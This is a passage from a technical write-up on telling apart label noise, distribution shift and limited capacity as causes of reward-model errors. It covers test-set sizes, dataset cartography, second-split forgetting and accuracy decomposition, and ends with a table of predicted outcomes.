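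Le and colleagues published enough results for a real version of half this table. Their study includes small and large models trained on original labels from two helpfulness datasets. These are the Llama models' accuracies on HelpSteer3's test pairs:

| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 64.3% | 67.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 79.3% |

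Changing the training data added 9.8 points for the small model and 11.6 for the large one, an interaction of about 2 points between shift and size. For the Qwen models, the gains were 14.1 and 13.9 points, so there was almost no interaction. In both families, changing the data helped much more than changing the size.

The design falls short of the ideal in three ways. The small models trained on 57,698 pairs from Anthropic's data but only 8,854 from HelpSteer3. The two datasets also have different labelling rules, so part of the gain comes from learning the new judges' preferences. Nobody corrected the labels, so noise could affect every figure in the table.

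### How many test pairs the comparison needs

With 500 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. If the errors in two accuracies were independent, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 3 points, and the 4-point gain from corrected labels could easily be due to chance.

Testing both models on the same pairs usually helps, because pairs that both models rank correctly, or both rank wrongly, don't affect the difference. Let $d$ be the share of pairs that exactly one of the models ranks correctly, $g$ the difference in accuracy and $n$ the number of pairs. The standard error of the difference is then

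$$\sqrt{\frac{d - g^2}{n}}$$

If the models differ on 20% of 500 pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 2.0 percentage points, so a 4-point gain is only just distinguishable from zero. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error would be 1.0 point.

Estimating an interaction takes more data because it combines four accuracies. If their errors are independent, the standard error of an interaction is about 4 points with 500 pairs and 1.2 points with 5,000, so the smaller test could not distinguish the 3-point interactions in the example from noise. Retraining the same model with a different random seed also changes its accuracy, typically by a few tenths of a point in the experiments of Le and colleagues, so a developer should repeat each run.

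Relabelling thousands of test pairs is expensive, but the original labels can help compare models. If 10% of them are wrong at random, a true accuracy gain of 4 points appears as 3.2. This shortcut fails if the annotators' mistakes follow a pattern, because a model that has learned those mistakes would score higher for repeating them.

Training the models also costs money. The whole study by Le and colleagues, with six datasets, two model families and several training methods, took about 2,400 hours of computing time on a single graphics processor. Training eight models on one pair of datasets would take far less, so the labels are likely to cost more than the training.

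### Cheaper signals from a finished reward model

Changing only the prompts or only the responses shows which part of a distribution shift lowers the reward model's accuracy. LeVine and colleagues did this by translating one or the other, without retraining the model. A developer could instead collect responses to the old prompts from the new language model, and responses to the new prompts from the old one. Each set needs its own labels, because the better response in a pair can change when the prompt changes. Accuracy may also fall because the new pairs are harder or their labels are noisier, so this test helps mainly after other evidence suggests a distribution shift.

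Calibration error is a poor way to tell the sources apart. It fell when LeVine and colleagues translated the prompts but rose when they translated the responses. It also fell when Shen and colleagues flipped training labels, so a fall can accompany either shift or noise. A developer who watched only for a rise would have missed the translated prompts.

Disagreement between reward models is more useful, though it too has several possible causes. Jeon and colleagues found that image classifiers differing only in their random starting points varied more in accuracy on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. But reward models can also disagree because two responses are nearly equal or hard to compare. Models can also agree and be wrong, for example if they have all learned to prefer longer responses. When all the models confidently contradict a label, as in the *Secrets of RLHF* experiment,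 the label is worth checking, though it may be a correct exception to a pattern they have all learned.

Learning curves show how accuracy changes with the amount of training data. If accuracy keeps rising on familiar pairs but not on the new prompts, shift is a likely cause. Shen and colleagues saw this pattern in several datasets, where adding training pairs improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset but often didn't improve RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them. The largest gains on held-out pairs were for PKU-SafeRLHF, at 2.4% to 4.7% for each doubling of the data.

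A curve that levels off on familiar pairs is harder to interpret, because systematic noise and limited capacity can both cause it. Comparing curves for two model sizes can help, because if capacity is the limit, the smaller model should level off sooner and at a lower accuracy. Shen and colleagues found instead that their 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling of the training pairs than the smaller models did, perhaps because the larger models needed fewer pairs to reach a given accuracy. Their curves therefore give no sign that the smaller models had reached a limit.

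When Shen and colleagues deliberately flipped labels, confidence fell fastest in reward models trained on HH-RLHF or a set of Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers suggest that HH-RLHF's labels may have been noisier to begin with. But they also found that its response pairs were much more alike than UltraFeedback's, so near-ties could also cause the faster drop.

### Maps of training dynamics

Swayamdipta and colleagues developed dataset cartography, which maps training data using a single training run. After each pass through the data, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each example's label. They plotted each example by the average of these probabilities, called confidence, and their standard deviation, called variability. Examples with low variability are easy to learn if their confidence is high and hard to learn if it is low. Examples with high variability are ambiguous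 to the model.

To test whether hard-to-learn examples were mislabelled, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of common-sense reasoning questions. The model's confidence on the flipped examples fell, and a simple classifier using only confidence identified them perfectly in a small test. This was an easy version of the task, because the researchers had flipped only easy-to-learn examples.

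To check the classifier on the original labels, two of the researchers re-annotated a sample. They judged 67% of the WinoGrande examples it flagged to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of those it did not flag. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 4%. So about a quarter to a third of the flagged examples had clear, correct labels. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), which measures how much an input helps a particular model predict its label, also found the lowest values among hard-to-learn examples, which it describes as often mislabelled.

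Removing every example in the hard-to-learn region could therefore do harm. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a language model on only the hardest third of WinoGrande, its accuracy on a related but separate test was 87.2%, compared with 85.6% for a random third and 86.0% for all the data. Training on the most ambiguous third gave 87.6%. These results are for sentence classification, but they suggest that hard examples are not generally harmful.

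Verhoeven and colleagues cite two studies that applied this kind of map to reward models, Lee and colleagues (2025) and *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). *A Long Way to Go* links reward models' preference for length to their failure to learn clear features from most pairs. In that study, a reward model trained on WebGPT, a dataset of human judgements on answers to open-ended questions, ranked 61.5% of held-out pairs correctly, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. After Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones, accuracy fell to 52.6%. The model had learned little from these pairs except length. Low confidence therefore needs a further test, because a map can reveal that most pairs remained unlearned but not whether their labels were wrong or the 7-billion-parameter model was unable to judge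 them.

Counterfactual memorisation has a similar limit, since the pairs a model has to memorise could be mislabelled, or could be correctly labelled exceptions. It also takes many more training runs.

### Second-split forgetting

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, set out to separate mislabelled examples from other hard ones. Their method has three steps:

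1. Split the data into two halves at random and train a model on one half until it fits every label.
2. Continue training the same model on the other half only.
3. Record how soon the model stops giving each example in the original half its label.

When training moved to the other half of the data, mislabelled examples were forgotten quickly, rare ones slowly, and complex ones usually not at all. The other half contains many correctly labelled examples similar to a mislabelled one, and training on them moves its prediction back towards the correct label. A rare example has few similar examples there, so its prediction changes slowly. A complex example belongs to a larger group, and training on more examples from that group reinforces what the model learned about it.

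Maini and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in several image datasets and measured how well each signal ranked the flipped examples above the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, forgetting time ranked a random mislabelled example above a random clean one 94% of the time, compared with 74% for the time taken to learn an example. Its advantage over other signals was smaller, and some beat it. Average confidence during the original training scored 95% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which sorts images into 100 classes, cumulative accuracy scored 90% and forgetting time 87%. Combining learning and forgetting times gave the best result on CIFAR-10, at 96%.

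The method also worked on text. Maini and colleagues trained a language model on film reviews and listed ten sentences that it forgot early, all of which had wrong labels. One was "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly", which the dataset labels as negative.

The method has been tested on images and film reviews, but none of the reward model studies described so far uses it. Applying it to preference pairs looks straightforward, since a reward model forgets a pair when the pair's margin changes sign, but there are three main problems. Developers usually train reward models for only one or a few passes, so the models may never fit the pairs they are supposed to forget. The result is also sensitive to the learning rate in the second stage, because the model forgets nothing if the rate is very low and everything if it is very high. Finally, if the annotators of both halves share a bias,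 training on the second half reinforces the wrong labels instead of correcting them.

This test may not distinguish pairs beyond a model's capacity from mislabelled ones. The complex images in these experiments were slow to learn but within the model's capacity. A reward model with no feature that tracks the algebra in two worked solutions can fit the pair only by memorising it, and may then forget it as quickly as a mislabelled pair. Repeating the test with a larger model might help, because that model should retain the pair if the label is correct.

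### Decomposing a fall in accuracy

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method that needs labels from the new data but no retraining. It compares accuracy on source data and new data after adjusting both to the same mix of examples. For preference pairs, this would divide the fall into three parts:

$$A_P - A_Q = (A_P - A_P^S) + (A_P^S - A_Q^S) + (A_Q^S - A_Q)$$

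$A_P$ and $A_Q$ are the model's accuracies on the source and new pairs. The superscript $S$ marks the same accuracies after reweighting to a shared mix, which gives most weight to kinds of pair that are common in both datasets.

Suppose, in another invented example, that the source has 80% everyday questions and 20% coding questions, and that these shares are reversed in the new data. The reward model scores 80% on everyday questions and 60% on coding in the source, but 75% and 55% in the new data. Its overall accuracy falls from 76% to 59%. In the shared mix, each kind of question makes up half, which gives accuracies of 70% for the source and 65% for the new data. The 17-point fall then has these parts:

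- 6 points because the new data contain more of the coding questions that the model already found hard
- 5 points because the model does worse on the same kinds of question
- 6 points because the new data contain still more coding questions than the shared mix

With real text, nobody can list all the kinds of pair in advance. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict whether an example comes from the source or the new data. If the datasets are the same size and $\pi$ is the classifier's probability that an example is new, source examples are weighted in proportion to $\pi$ and new examples in proportion to $1-\pi$. Overall, this gives the most weight to examples that the classifier can't confidently assign to either dataset.

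They tested the method on predicting employment from census data. A model trained on West Virginia data that left out education was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a difference in how the recorded facts related to employment in the two states. Adding education to the data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, the model was trained only on people aged 25 or under, and the method correctly attributed most of the drop in accuracy to unfamiliar examples.

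For reward models, the middle term would combine label noise with a changed preference rule. Cai and colleagues list changes in measurement error among that term's possible causes. Pairs beyond the model's capacity have no term of their own. They would appear as hard examples in either of the other two terms if they were more common in the new data, and would not appear at all if they were equally common in both datasets.

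The answer also depends on how the classifier represents the text. Cai and colleagues applied their method to satellite images, giving the classifier a network's internal features as input. When they trained the network to produce similar features for old and new images, the loss from unfamiliar features shrank, but the loss from changed labels grew, and overall accuracy did not improve. Likewise, if a reward model's hidden representation omits part of the prompt, pairs that need different labels may have the same representation, and the method will report a changed rule where none exists. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) suggests applying a later method of this kind to text through compact numerical representations or interpretable concepts, and says that analysing text directly needs more work. Neither paper's experiments include reward models.

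### Predictions for each measurement

The table lists the result we would expect from each measurement if only one source caused the errors. Some entries are based on the experiments above, while others, especially in the capacity column, are inferred only from how each source works.

| Measurement | Label noise | Distribution shift | Limited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel test pairs | Many labels change | Few labels change | Few labels change |
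| Correct the training labels and retrain | Accuracy rises | Little change | Little change |
| Train on an equal number of new pairs | Little change if the new labels are equally noisy | Accuracy rises | Little change |
| Train a larger model on the same pairs | Little change, unless it resists noise better | May rise if it generalises better | Accuracy rises, most clearly after training on new pairs |
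| Change only prompts or only responses | No consistent fall | Falls when the unfamiliar part changes | Falls only if the changed pairs are harder |
| Calibration error | Can fall | Can rise or fall | No clear prediction |
| Disagreement between reward models | Models jointly contradict random mistakes but may share a systematic bias | Usually higher on new prompts | Higher between small and large models |
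| Learning curves | Rise slowly with random mistakes; level off with systematic ones | Rise on familiar pairs but much less on new ones | Level off lower for the smaller model |
| Map of training dynamics | Low confidence | Says little about prompts outside the training data | Low confidence |
| Second-split forgetting | Fast for random mistakes | Slow for rare kinds of pair | None for hard pairs the model can learn; perhaps fast for pairs it only memorised |
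| Decomposition of the fall in accuracy | Worse accuracy on the same kinds of pair, if the new labels are noisier | Loss on unfamiliar pairs, or a changed preference rule | Loss from a larger share of hard pairs |
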